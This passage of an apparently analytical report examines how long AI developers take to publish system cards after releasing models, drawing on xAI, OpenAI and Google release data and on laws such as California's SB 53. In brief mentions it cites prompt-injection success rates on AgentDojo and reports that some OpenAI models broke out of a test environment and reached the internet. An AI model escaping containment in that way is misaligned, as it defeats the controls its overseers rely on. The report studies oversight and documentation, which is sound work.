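- A release is a new model if the developer has not used its name or version number before, as with GPT-4.1.
- It is a variant if the developer adds a word to an existing number, as with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.
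- It is an update if the developer changes the model but keeps the name, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025.
- Moving an unchanged model from preview to general release is not a new release.

Anyone who uses these rules should publish a narrow count of new models and a broad count that adds variants and updates, because many small, promptly documented updates can hide one badly documented launch in a broad average. For its May update, Google repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests and none of the other tests for severe risks. The new version solved two more medium challenges on the hacking benchmark than the March version. Google reported these results in a card dated 9 May. If the "05-06" in the version's name is its release date, the lag was three days. The average lag is then 12.5 days in a broad count of the two versions, but 22 days in a narrow count, which includes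 only the March release.

Another problem with counting updates is that outsiders may not notice them. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced the model behind one of its services in September 2026 while the name developers use to call it stayed the same. That change was on record, but a count of updates will miss any that a company doesn't disclose, which makes secretive companies look better than they should. This is a good reason to treat the narrow count as the main one.

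A page for a model variant should not count as a card if it only links to an older model's card, because it adds no information about the model people are using. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) should count, even though half of its contents are elsewhere. It refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for the training data, known limitations and safety policies, and to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card for more on severe risks. But it includes safety scores for the new model, and Google ran extra cybersecurity tests on that model because earlier models in the series had reached an alert threshold.

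### Missing cards and survival curves

A model without a card has no exact lag, but it should still be counted because its lag is known to be longer than the time since its release. Grok 4 had been out for eight days when Fortune (2025) reported on 17 July 2025 that it still had no safety report, so its entry on that date would be "more than eight days". Statisticians call this a censored observation, a value known only to lie beyond some limit. The entry became exactly 42 days once xAI published the card in August. GPT-4.1, for which OpenAI planned no card, would have an entry of "more than 600 days" on 5 December 2026.

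Suppose a company has made six releases. It published three cards on the day of release, one after 22 days and one after 42 days, and the last release still has no card after 200 days. The average of the five known lags is about 13 days. If the company published the sixth card now, the average would rise to 44 days. Averaging only the known lags therefore makes a company look more open if it never publishes a late card.

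A survival curve avoids this. The method comes from medicine, where some patients are still alive when a study ends. Here the curve plots the share of releases that still have no card a given number of days after release. The usual calculation, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, counts days from each release. On each day when a card appears, it multiplies the current share by 1 − d/n, where d is the number of cards published that day and n is the number of releases that were still under observation and without a card just before.

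| Days after release | Releases without a card just before | Cards published | Share still without a card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 22 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 42 | 2 | 1 | 17% |

After day 42 the curve stays at 17 per cent, which represents the missing card. Simple counting would give the same figures here, but the method is more helpful when some releases are recent. Suppose a seventh release came out 30 days before the count and has no card yet. It is included in the calculation for the first 30 days as a release without a card, and then drops out. The shares become 57, 43 and 21 per cent. This uses the month of evidence from the seventh release without counting its card as permanently missing, which would be too harsh.

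The method assumes that recent releases will get their cards about as quickly as older ones did. This fails if a company has just changed its policy, so it is better to draw separate curves for the periods before and after a known change. Models may also be withdrawn soon after release. Google, for example, planned to turn off the May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 19 June 2025, after about six weeks. If a company withdraws a preview that never had a card, the preview should stay in the count as missing, because its users had no card for the whole of its life. Ending its follow-up on the day of withdrawal would remove one of the worst cases from the curve.

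### How much six releases can show

Three late or missing cards in six releases is a rate of 50 per cent, but six is a small number. A confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit such a result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small counts. For k late cards in n releases, with p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its two ends are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

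With k = 3 and n = 6, the interval runs from about 19 to 81 per cent, so the company might usually publish on time and have had a bad year, or it might usually publish late.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers rewrite their safety frameworks, also uses the Wilson interval because many of its groups are small. The simpler textbook formula, the Wald interval, is unreliable for small groups. For a company with no late cards in six releases, it gives a range from zero to zero, which wrongly implies that the company will never be late. The Wilson interval for the same record runs from zero to 39 per cent. This overlaps with the interval for three late cards in six, so the difference between the two records is less certain than it looks.

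More releases narrow the intervals considerably. For the careful and careless developers imagined earlier, with 5 and 20 late cards in 50 releases, the intervals are about 4 to 21 per cent and 28 to 54 per cent, which no longer overlap. A ranking of companies by lateness is therefore not very informative until each has a few dozen releases, unless the differences are extreme.

Intervals seem appropriate here even though the six releases are all the company has made. Readers want to know how the company tends to behave, and six releases are limited evidence of that. Zhu likewise reported intervals for a complete collection of safety frameworks, interpreting the intervals as statements about the process that produced the documents.

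The formula also treats each release as a separate event, which is often untrue. GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions lacked cards because of one decision. Counting them as three missing cards would make the evidence look three times as large as it is, which is the main reason to count one launch as one release. Zhu warns of the same effect among changes that a developer makes in a single revision.

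### Bad dates and replaced files

The card for Gemini 3.5 Flash is dated only "May 2026", although Google had put an exact day on its Gemini 2.5 Pro card a year earlier. If a model came out on 20 May and its card gives only the month, the card may have been on time or up to 11 days late. Epoch AI fills such gaps with the 15th of the month, or with 1 July if it knows only the year. This is harmless when the data cover decades of AI history, but it can create an error of about two weeks in documentation lag, so the lag is better recorded as a range from the earliest to the latest possible value.

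Time zones cause smaller errors. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), when it was already 17 July in Shanghai. Coders should convert dates to UTC where they can and treat a lag of one day as on time.

Taking the publication date from the current version of a system card can give the wrong lag if the developer has replaced the original file. Google's web address for the Gemini 2.5 Pro card now leads to the version of 9 May, but a copy of the original on another website has the line "Model card published April 16, 2025". Using the May date would give a lag of 45 days instead of 22. The May version also omits Google's promise in the April version of a report on dangerous capabilities, "coming soon".

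Zhu examined the safety frameworks of twelve developers and found nine files that a developer had replaced without a new version number. Most of the edits were trivial, but Meta had narrowed its framework by deleting the words "match or", so that it no longer covered models that only equalled the best. xAI removed the UK AI Security Institute from a list in its framework on 22 August 2025, at about the time it deleted the paragraph on the institute's tests from the Grok 4 card. But xAI revised the Grok 4.6 card openly, keeping the original date of 12 August 2026 and adding a changelog on 17 August with corrected results for four tests, including those for self-harm and dishonesty. The lag for that release should be calculated using 12 August, with the revision recorded in a separate column.

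Web archives such as the Internet Archive save dated copies of web pages, so they can recover some of what companies overwrite. A card was published by the date of the first copy that contains it, and probably after the date of the last copy without it. If those copies are three weeks apart, the publication date is uncertain by three weeks. A page may also be missing from the archive. Zhu obtained fourteen files from the Internet Archive but could not retrieve three versions known to exist.

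Zhu's order of work is worth copying. Zhu started with the developer's own pages and version histories, then checked announcements, and then the archive, using other people's lists only as leads. Zhu saved every file with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. Anyone who downloads the document later can recalculate the code to check whether their copy is the same.

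### A coding sheet

Two people should agree on written rules, fill in the sheet separately, and compare their entries only at the end. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) used two reviewers in this way to classify 730 recommendations about AI testing. Their agreement on the simpler categories, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.87 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The paper also found the same model under names as different as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", so the sheet needs a place for aliases.

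Coders agree less when categories are vague. Zhu had two AI models repeat part of the coding. Measured on a similar scale, their agreement with the original was almost perfect on whether a change to a framework was material. It was only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced the change fully, partly or not at all, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreement was over "partly". The sheet below therefore uses dates and yes-or-no facts wherever possible, and avoids grades such as "somewhat late" or "adequate card". Coders are most likely to disagree about whether a document counts as a card, and they should publish how often they disagreed on that.

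| Field | Rule | Entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Names | The developer's name for the model, plus any aliases | Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25); "Preview" in the first card |
| Type | New model, variant or update, judged by name | New model |
| Release date | First day in UTC when anyone except staff and testers could use it; note who | 25 March 2025; developers and subscribers |
| Other access dates | Free users, open weights, general release | Free users by 31 March; general release of a later version on 17 June |
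| First card | First document devoted to the model or its launch group that describes safety tests of it | 16 April 2025 |
| Severe-risk results | First publication of results for weapons, hacking or loss of control | 28 April 2025 |
| Technical report | Date of the full report, if there is one | 17 June 2025, possibly later that month |
| Uncertain dates | Earliest and latest possible day; never a midpoint | Technical report, 17 to 30 June |
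| Status on the counting date | Published, missing, or none planned | Published |
| Revisions | Date of each known change, and whether the developer announced it | 28 April; 9 May, marked as an update |
| Evidence | Address, saved file, hash and archived copy for each date | Google's announcement; copy of the April card on another site |
| Lag | First card minus release date; "more than" the days elapsed if there is no card | 22 days |

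## The release record across developers, 2024 to 2026

Nobody seems to publish a dataset of release dates and system card dates for the leading AI developers. The two tables in this section compile dates, mostly from the companies' own announcements and cards. Each delay runs from the first day outsiders could use a model to the date of its first card. xAI has the clearest series, because nearly all its cards since Grok 4 carry an exact date.

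### xAI after Grok 4

xAI became punctual soon after the dispute over Grok 4. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), for a model aimed at programmers, bears the date 26 August 2025, six days after the late Grok 4 card. Sim, a platform for building AI agents that keeps a catalogue of models, lists the release as 28 August, which gives a lag of minus two days. The true gap may be smaller, since the card describes the model as already available through xAI's API and outside partners.

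The card for Grok 4 Fast is marked "Last updated: September 19, 2025", the day of the model's release. There may have been an earlier version, so the card was either on time or early. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November, also the day of release, which made it the third card in a row without a delay.

These cards were punctual but contained a mistake. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI admits that, because of an error in the test settings, the refusal scores in its earlier cards came from English prompts alone. The full test also has prompts in Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. Grok 4 Fast had scored zero for answering harmful requests. On the corrected test, the two versions of Grok 4.1 answered 5 and 7 per cent of them, though xAI warns against comparing the old and new results directly. Grok 4 Fast had a card on the first day, but its users had to wait another 59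 days to learn that its refusal score covered only English.

xAI's run of punctual system cards ended with Grok 4.20. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April 2026 and states that the model was already in the company's consumer apps. *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI's truth-first bet*, an article on an obscure news site, puts the beta release on 17 February. If that is right, the lag was 49 days, a week longer than Grok 4's. *Grok 4.3*, a page from Vercel, a cloud company that resells access to AI models, lists other xAI models with a release date of 9 March. These are probably versions of Grok 4.20, in which case developers had API access for 29 days before the card was published.

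Some of what the card contained would have been useful in March. On AgentDojo, a test in which hidden instructions try to hijack an AI agent, attacks succeeded 33 per cent of the time against Grok 4.20, compared with 5 per cent against Grok 4.1 in its reasoning mode. The beta may have behaved differently from the final model that xAI tested, but a developer moving an agent from Grok 4.1 to Grok 4.20 had good reason to want that result.

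Grok 4.3 reached the API on 30 April, according to Vercel. Microsoft's *Grok 4.3* product page refers customers to the model's card for details of xAI's safety tests, but the card has no confirmed date.

xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026, in connection with its acquisition by SpaceX, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). The company released Grok 4.5 that month. Axios' *Scoop* reported the launch on 8 July, when the model became available in the company's own developer tools and to all users of Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had also acquired. A day later, handyai's *Model Drop* noted that the model had no system card. Park's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026) accused the company of betting that customers would care more about price than transparency.

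SpaceXAI published its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) on 14 July, six days after Cursor's users had access to the model on 8 July. Park dates the public launch to 9 July, which would make the lag five days.

SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.5 looks rushed. Its section numbers jump from 2.7 to 2.9, and a revision on 20 July introduced a new mistake. In the first version, Grok 4.5 scored 85.3 per cent on a test of answering questions by web search, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.8. In the revision, the scores are 38.4 and 40.7, which are exactly the two models' scores on an unrelated test of forecasting from databases, so somebody almost certainly copied the wrong numbers.

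Another change in the revision matters more for safety. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, the first version listed Grok 4.5 at 80.4 per cent and Opus 4.8 at zero, because Opus 4.8 had refused the tasks. The revision gives Opus 4.8 a score of 78.1 per cent and adds two models that scored above Grok. The first version could have led readers to conclude that Grok 4.5 was far better at hacking than Opus 4.8, when the two were about level. All this suggests that SpaceXAI was still writing the card after the launch rather than withholding a finished one, although the tests may have been complete by then.

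The evidence conflicts on whether Grok 4.6 was released with a system card. SpaceXAI released the model on 12 August, and the card has the same date. But by 13 August Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) had reported that the model shipped without a card, "for the second consecutive release". Both could be true if the company uploaded the card after the date on its cover. The company corrected the card on 17 August, so the first version must have been out by then, at most five days after the model's release. There was probably no delay. Forkast, which also published Park's article, credits its stories to "minds" and appears to be machine-written, and it may have repeated its complaint about Grok 4.5.

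Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* refers to an official model card, again without a confirmed date. The launch post, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), has a short safety section, which reports, for example, that the model let through only 3.3 per cent of risky prompts on the company's own hacking test. The post is a sales page with a few flattering figures, and launch announcements should not count as cards. If any document describing a model's safety tests counted, this post could pass as a card and the lag would be zero.

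| Model | First outside users | First card | Lag in days | Source of the release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 | Sim |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 28 August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | −2 | Sim |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 or earlier | 0 or less | Sim |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 0 | xAI |
| Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 (beta) | 7 April 2026 | 49 | *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI’s truth-first bet* |
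| Grok 4.3 | 30 April 2026 | date unconfirmed | unknown | Vercel |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 | Axios |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 to 17 August 2026 | 0 to 5 | SiliconANGLE |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | date unconfirmed | unknown | SpaceXAI |

xAI says on its undated *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes detailed cards for each of its frontier models, but it doesn't promise when it will publish them. Every model in the table does have a card.

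### OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta

The longest completed lag in either table is OpenAI's for GPT-4o, and it predates the disputes of 2025. OpenAI released the model on 13 May 2024, when users could type to it but not yet use its voice mode, and published the system card 87 days later, on 8 August. Much of the card is about voice mode, which OpenAI had begun offering to a small group of subscribers only nine days before the card came out.

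OpenAI has also published many cards on time, including those for o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 and for GPT-5 that August. Its 2026 releases are harder to classify. It published a card alongside GPT-5.4, but the card covered the Thinking version and not Pro. If each launch is counted as one release, this one was on time, even though Pro had no card of its own. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a limited group, at the Trump administration's request, and Axios reported that the wide release would follow on 9 July. Park mentions a detailed system card for GPT-5.6, so the card seems to have been out by about then, but it is unclear whether the limited group had it.

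Before Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash as an experimental model on 11 December 2024 and made it generally available in February 2025. TechCrunch pointed out on 3 April that neither model had a card. Google was then defending the missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the ground that the model was experimental, but that reason could not apply to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already generally available. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published the card the same day.

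Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card on 22 May 2025. Park writes that the company has published safety documentation for every model since Claude 2, which fits Anthropic's own description of its practice. Meta published a model card with Llama 4 on 5 April 2025.

| Developer | Release | First outside users | First card | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 |
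| OpenAI | Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | none planned | more than 600 on 5 December 2026 |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 December 2024 | none by 3 April 2025 | more than 113 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
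| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 0 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | 5 April 2025 | 0 |

This second table is much less complete than the first. It includes only models whose release and card dates are both confirmed, or that had a confirmed period without a card, so it has no releases from 2026. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4, the Claude Fable models and Meta's Muse models are all missing. Some of these have dated cards, such as Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026), but a card's date alone does not show whether it was late.

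Chinese developers are difficult to compare on the same terms. Many release open-weight models with a "model card" that covers benchmark scores and installation but no safety tests, so it doesn't count as a system card when measuring delays. DeepSeek released R1 with a research paper in January 2025 and added a report on the model's safety about eight months later, in September, when the journal *Nature* published the paper. That is far longer than the delay for any card the American companies eventually published, though one model can't represent a whole country's industry.

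### How often cards were late

The lag between release and system card is known for seven of the nine Grok releases. If the Grok 4.6 card was on time, three of those seven cards were late (43 per cent, Wilson interval 16 to 75 per cent): those for Grok 4, Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5. Including the two undated cards would put the rate between three in nine and five in nine, depending on how many of them were late. Excluding Grok 4, which is in the series because its card was late, the rate among the dated cards is two in six.

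Five of the ten releases in the second table had a late or missing card, but this rate means very little because the table over-represents releases that drew complaints. The xAI series is better evidence because it includes the main Grok models whether or not anyone objected to them.

For the same reason, the tables cannot show whether lateness clusters by company. OpenAI, Google and xAI account for all eight lapses, but Anthropic and Meta have only one release each in the table. With no late cards in one release, the Wilson interval for the rate of late cards runs from zero to 79 per cent. Anthropic's good reputation rests on its stated practice and on reports like Park's, which give reason to expect a clean record but are not a count of its late cards.

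The type of release explains some of the lapses. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 were experimental or beta releases when outsiders first used them. GPT-4.1 was at first available only through the API, and Deep Research was a tool built on a model. The other three, GPT-4o, Grok 4 and Grok 4.5, were launched as new flagships with no experimental or beta label.

In the xAI series, the cards that xAI published on time were for smaller models or models that built closely on an earlier one. xAI describes Grok 4.1 as an update to Grok 4 and Grok 3, and Grok 4.6 is largely Grok 4.5 with more training. Two of the three late cards were for larger changes, Grok 4 and Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI calls Grok 4.5 the first release of a new family. The pattern may arise because an update can reuse the tests and text of the previous card, as the Grok 4.1 card did with its refusal test. Seven releases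 are too few to rule out chance, but if the pattern is real, it is unfortunate, because outsiders wait longest for cards on the models they know least about. The date of the Grok 4.7 card would be a useful check, since that model has a new and larger base.

### Lapses after criticism

Public criticism has not reliably prevented further lapses. After Fortune and researchers at rival companies criticized the release of Grok 4, xAI published three cards on time, then took 49 days to publish one for Grok 4.20. OpenAI had three lapses in less than a year, with GPT-4o, Deep Research and GPT-4.1. Google has the best record after criticism, though it is based on only one release. Its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, had a card on the first day.

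Criticism may do more to speed up a card that is already late. Google published the Gemini 2.5 Pro card a week after Fortune reported that it was missing, and SpaceXAI published the Grok 4.5 card five days after handyai noticed that it was missing. Either company might have been about to publish anyway. Grok 4 is a counterexample, since its card came 41 days after Willison first noted its absence.

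xAI's delays have become shorter, from 42 and 49 days to six and then at most five. If the Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7 cards also turn out to have been prompt, Grok 4.20 will look like the last long delay in the series.

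## Legal deadlines and what on-time cards contain

Since 1 January 2026, publishing a system card late can be illegal in California. *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The developer can put the required information in a system card, but this satisfies the law only if it publishes the card by the time it deploys the model.

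### What California requires

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning. It has no exception for models that a company labels experimental, beta or preview. Under the law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If the law had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, Google could have argued that the release was part of development because, as Doshi said at the time, it was collecting feedback to improve the model. That argument would have been hard to maintain once hundreds of millions of free users had access.

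OpenAI's reason for not documenting GPT-4.1 would not be valid under this law either. The law requires a report on any model trained with enough compute, even if it is weaker than rivals' models or its developer's own best.

Every frontier developer must state its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these is a safety result. A large frontier developer, which is one with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates, must add summaries of:

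- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- other steps it took to follow the framework for this model

Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A card can therefore leave out bias, self-harm and most jailbreak results and still comply.

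The rule about release dates helps anyone measuring lag, because the developer must state the date in writing. But the law does not require a date on the report itself, so one of the two dates needed to calculate the lag can still be missing.

A large developer that fails to publish a compliant report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and far less for the leading developers. Amendments cut it from $10 million, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. The law does not specify whether a delay of 49 days is one violation or 49. Smaller developers have the same deadline but face no penalty for missing it.

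An analysis for the California State Assembly calls the bill a "very light-touch approach". The bill is much narrower than SB 1047, which covered the same subject and which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

### Gaps in the rule

Outsiders often cannot tell whether the law covers a model, because developers seldom publish how much compute they used. The definition can also miss small but capable models. It counts the compute a developer uses to train a model and the earlier model it is built from, but does not mention the compute used to train a larger model whose answers a smaller one learns from. A company could train a strong small model on its flagship's outputs without having to report on it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

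Developers also partly decide which updates need a report. A large developer must describe in its framework how it determines that a model is "substantially modified", but the law sets no minimum standard. Companies might differ on whether to document a release like Google's May 2025 update to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A developer can easily meet the content requirements in a few words. The law calls for summaries and sets no minimum length. A developer may also redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if it describes and justifies the redaction where it can. It must describe the extent of outside testing but need not name the testers, so a phrase like "third-party testing" in the Grok 4 card might be enough.

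The public deadline does not cover models that a company uses only internally. Large developers send summaries of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the state keeps these confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public.

Despite these gaps, SB 53 makes large developers finish their assessments before release, because their reports must include the results. This matters more than whether a report is on time. No outsider could confirm that the assessments of the three disputed models of 2025 were finished before release. A first card like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which described Google's report on dangerous capabilities as "coming soon", would probably not comply with SB 53. The exception is a developer whose framework allows it to rely on an earlier model's results, because it may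 have no new assessment to finish.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have copied California's timing rule almost word for word. New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert. The act's definitions, thresholds and required report contents match California's. Its penalties are higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also write further rules, including additional publication requirements. The office could use that power to close some of the gaps in California's law.

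Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws as a de facto national standard. The second description is more accurate for the timing of reports, because a company that complies in California will also meet the deadline in the other two states.

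Illinois does add two requirements. Large developers must provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. Wilson Sonsini notes that neither California nor New York requires this. From 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law, including its deadline for reports. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor could therefore find out whether a company had finished its tests before a release, which outsiders have never been able to do.

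The Illinois Act sets no separate start date for the duty to publish a transparency report, so on a plain reading the duty begins with the rest of the Act on 1 January 2027. But large developers do not need the framework on which the report's risk summaries depend until a year later, though in practice California already requires them to have one.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules apply from 2 August 2025 and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026. Signatories to the code's safety and security chapter (European Commission, 2025) promise to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time they place a model on the market. They may send it up to 15 business days late if the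 office considers them to be acting in good faith and they first provide an interim report that includes their justification for treating the risks as acceptable.

Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came 16 business days after the release, one day more than the 15 the European code would allow for a full report to the regulator. The code requires signatories to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it sets no date for publication, so a signatory could meet every European deadline without publishing a system card.

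| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement a year later |
| Report due | By deployment | By deployment | By deployment | By market placement, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Who can read it | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone | The AI Office; a public summary only where necessary |
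| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Set by the AI Act, not the code |

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

The obvious way to judge SB 53 is to compare lags before and after 1 January 2026, but so far only xAI's series is long enough to try. One of the four dated cards for its 2025 releases since Grok 4 was late, compared with two of the three dated cards for 2026, so the deadline has not eliminated late cards. The Wilson intervals for those rates run from 5 to 70 per cent and from 21 to 94 per cent, which makes the comparison nearly worthless as a measure of the law's effect.

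The 49-day lag of Grok 4.20 may have been unlawful. That depends on whether the beta release date is right, whether the model's training exceeded 10^26 operations, and whether xAI had published the required information elsewhere. The same questions apply to the six-day lag of Grok 4.5.

Even with many more releases, a simple comparison could mislead. Newsom signed SB 53 three months before it took effect, so companies had time to change their practices early. Google published its Gemini 3 Pro card on release day in November 2025, which could have been preparation for the law, a response to the parliamentarians' letter, or neither. Other circumstances also changed, as the EU's rules began to apply in August 2025 and xAI became part of SpaceX.

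A better method is to compare models above the compute threshold with models below it. Both groups face the same press criticism and the same pace of competition, but only the first has the deadline. The estimate is then:

effect = (change in late rate above the threshold) − (change in late rate below it)

Suppose the share of late cards falls from 40 to 5 per cent among large models and from 40 to 30 per cent among small ones. A simple before-and-after comparison of large models would attribute the whole drop of 35 percentage points to the law. Subtracting the 10-point drop among small models leaves 25. If a company prepares all its cards in the same way, however, its cards for small models will also become punctual, and this method will underestimate the law's effect. A bigger, practical obstacle is that sorting the models into the two groups requires knowing their compute.

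Even if a good study found that the law had shortened lags, that would not show a change in safety culture. A legal department can make sure that a card goes up on release day without anyone giving more weight to what it contains. The European code calls for signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture", and publishing on time is not among the seven examples it gives of signs to look for. Those examples include staff who are comfortable raising concerns, internal reports that lead to action, and no retaliation against whistleblowers.

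Economists call this problem Goodhart's law: a measure tends to become less informative once people have a reason to aim at it. In the earlier example, the careful developer publishes one card in ten late and the careless one publishes four in ten late, so a run of ten on-time cards is about 58 times as likely from the careful developer. If a legal deadline cut their rates of late cards to 1 and 5 per cent, the same run would be only about 1.5 times as likely from the careful developer, and an assessor could learn almost nothing from it.

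Late cards still help identify bad performers after a law sets a deadline. In this example, the careless developer was four times as likely as the careful one to publish a card late before the law took effect, and is five times as likely afterwards. The increase seems realistic, because a company that misses a legal deadline has either ignored legal advice or failed to seek it. However, publishing on time no longer identifies good performers, so an assessor has to read the cards to compare companies that all meet the deadline.

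### The missing risk tiers at OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the complaint was about content missing from the system cards, rather than lateness, for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

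OpenAI had promised in May, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would give the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and the tier would determine which safeguards the model needed. According to Nolan and Forlini, none of the three cards mentions the tiers or has a section for any of the four categories.

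OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It did assess GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its older Preparedness Framework. Astra received the framework's highest rating for cyber risk, "critical", which applies to models that can carry out advanced cyberattacks autonomously. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says the newer document explains how its practices fit legal requirements.

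This is a reasonable answer for cyberattacks and perhaps for weapons, which the older framework covers. A reader of the Astra card learns that the model is dangerous in the hands of a hacker, even if the rating comes from a different scale. The answer is much weaker for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk, and SB 53 lists a model evading its developer's control as one route to catastrophe. There was already evidence of the risk, since OpenAI had disclosed in July that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet.

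OpenAI has few defences under SB 53. If it assigned a loss-of-control tier and kept it private, its card omits the result of an assessment under its own framework, which SB 53 requires it to summarise. If it never assigned one, it did not follow the framework, which is a separate violation. OpenAI may have given the tiers to the EU's AI Office, since it wrote the framework for Europe as well as California, but a confidential report would not satisfy California's duty to publish. Its strongest defence would be wording in the framework that lets other ratings replace the tiers. The case against OpenAI is weakest for harmful manipulation, which California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention.

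On this evidence, the Midas Project seems to be right about loss of control, though a court might disagree. The Astra card does have a long section on alignment, with tests relevant to that danger. Readers therefore have some of the evidence but not OpenAI's overall judgement, which determines the safeguards.

The Midas Project had made an earlier complaint in February, when it alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model rated high for cyber risk, without safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the Preparedness Framework required. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the model's system card had clarified it. According to that card, the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, which OpenAI believed the model lacked. OpenAI may always have meant this, but outsiders cannot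 easily check a company's compliance when it explains a rule in the same document in which it reports having followed it.

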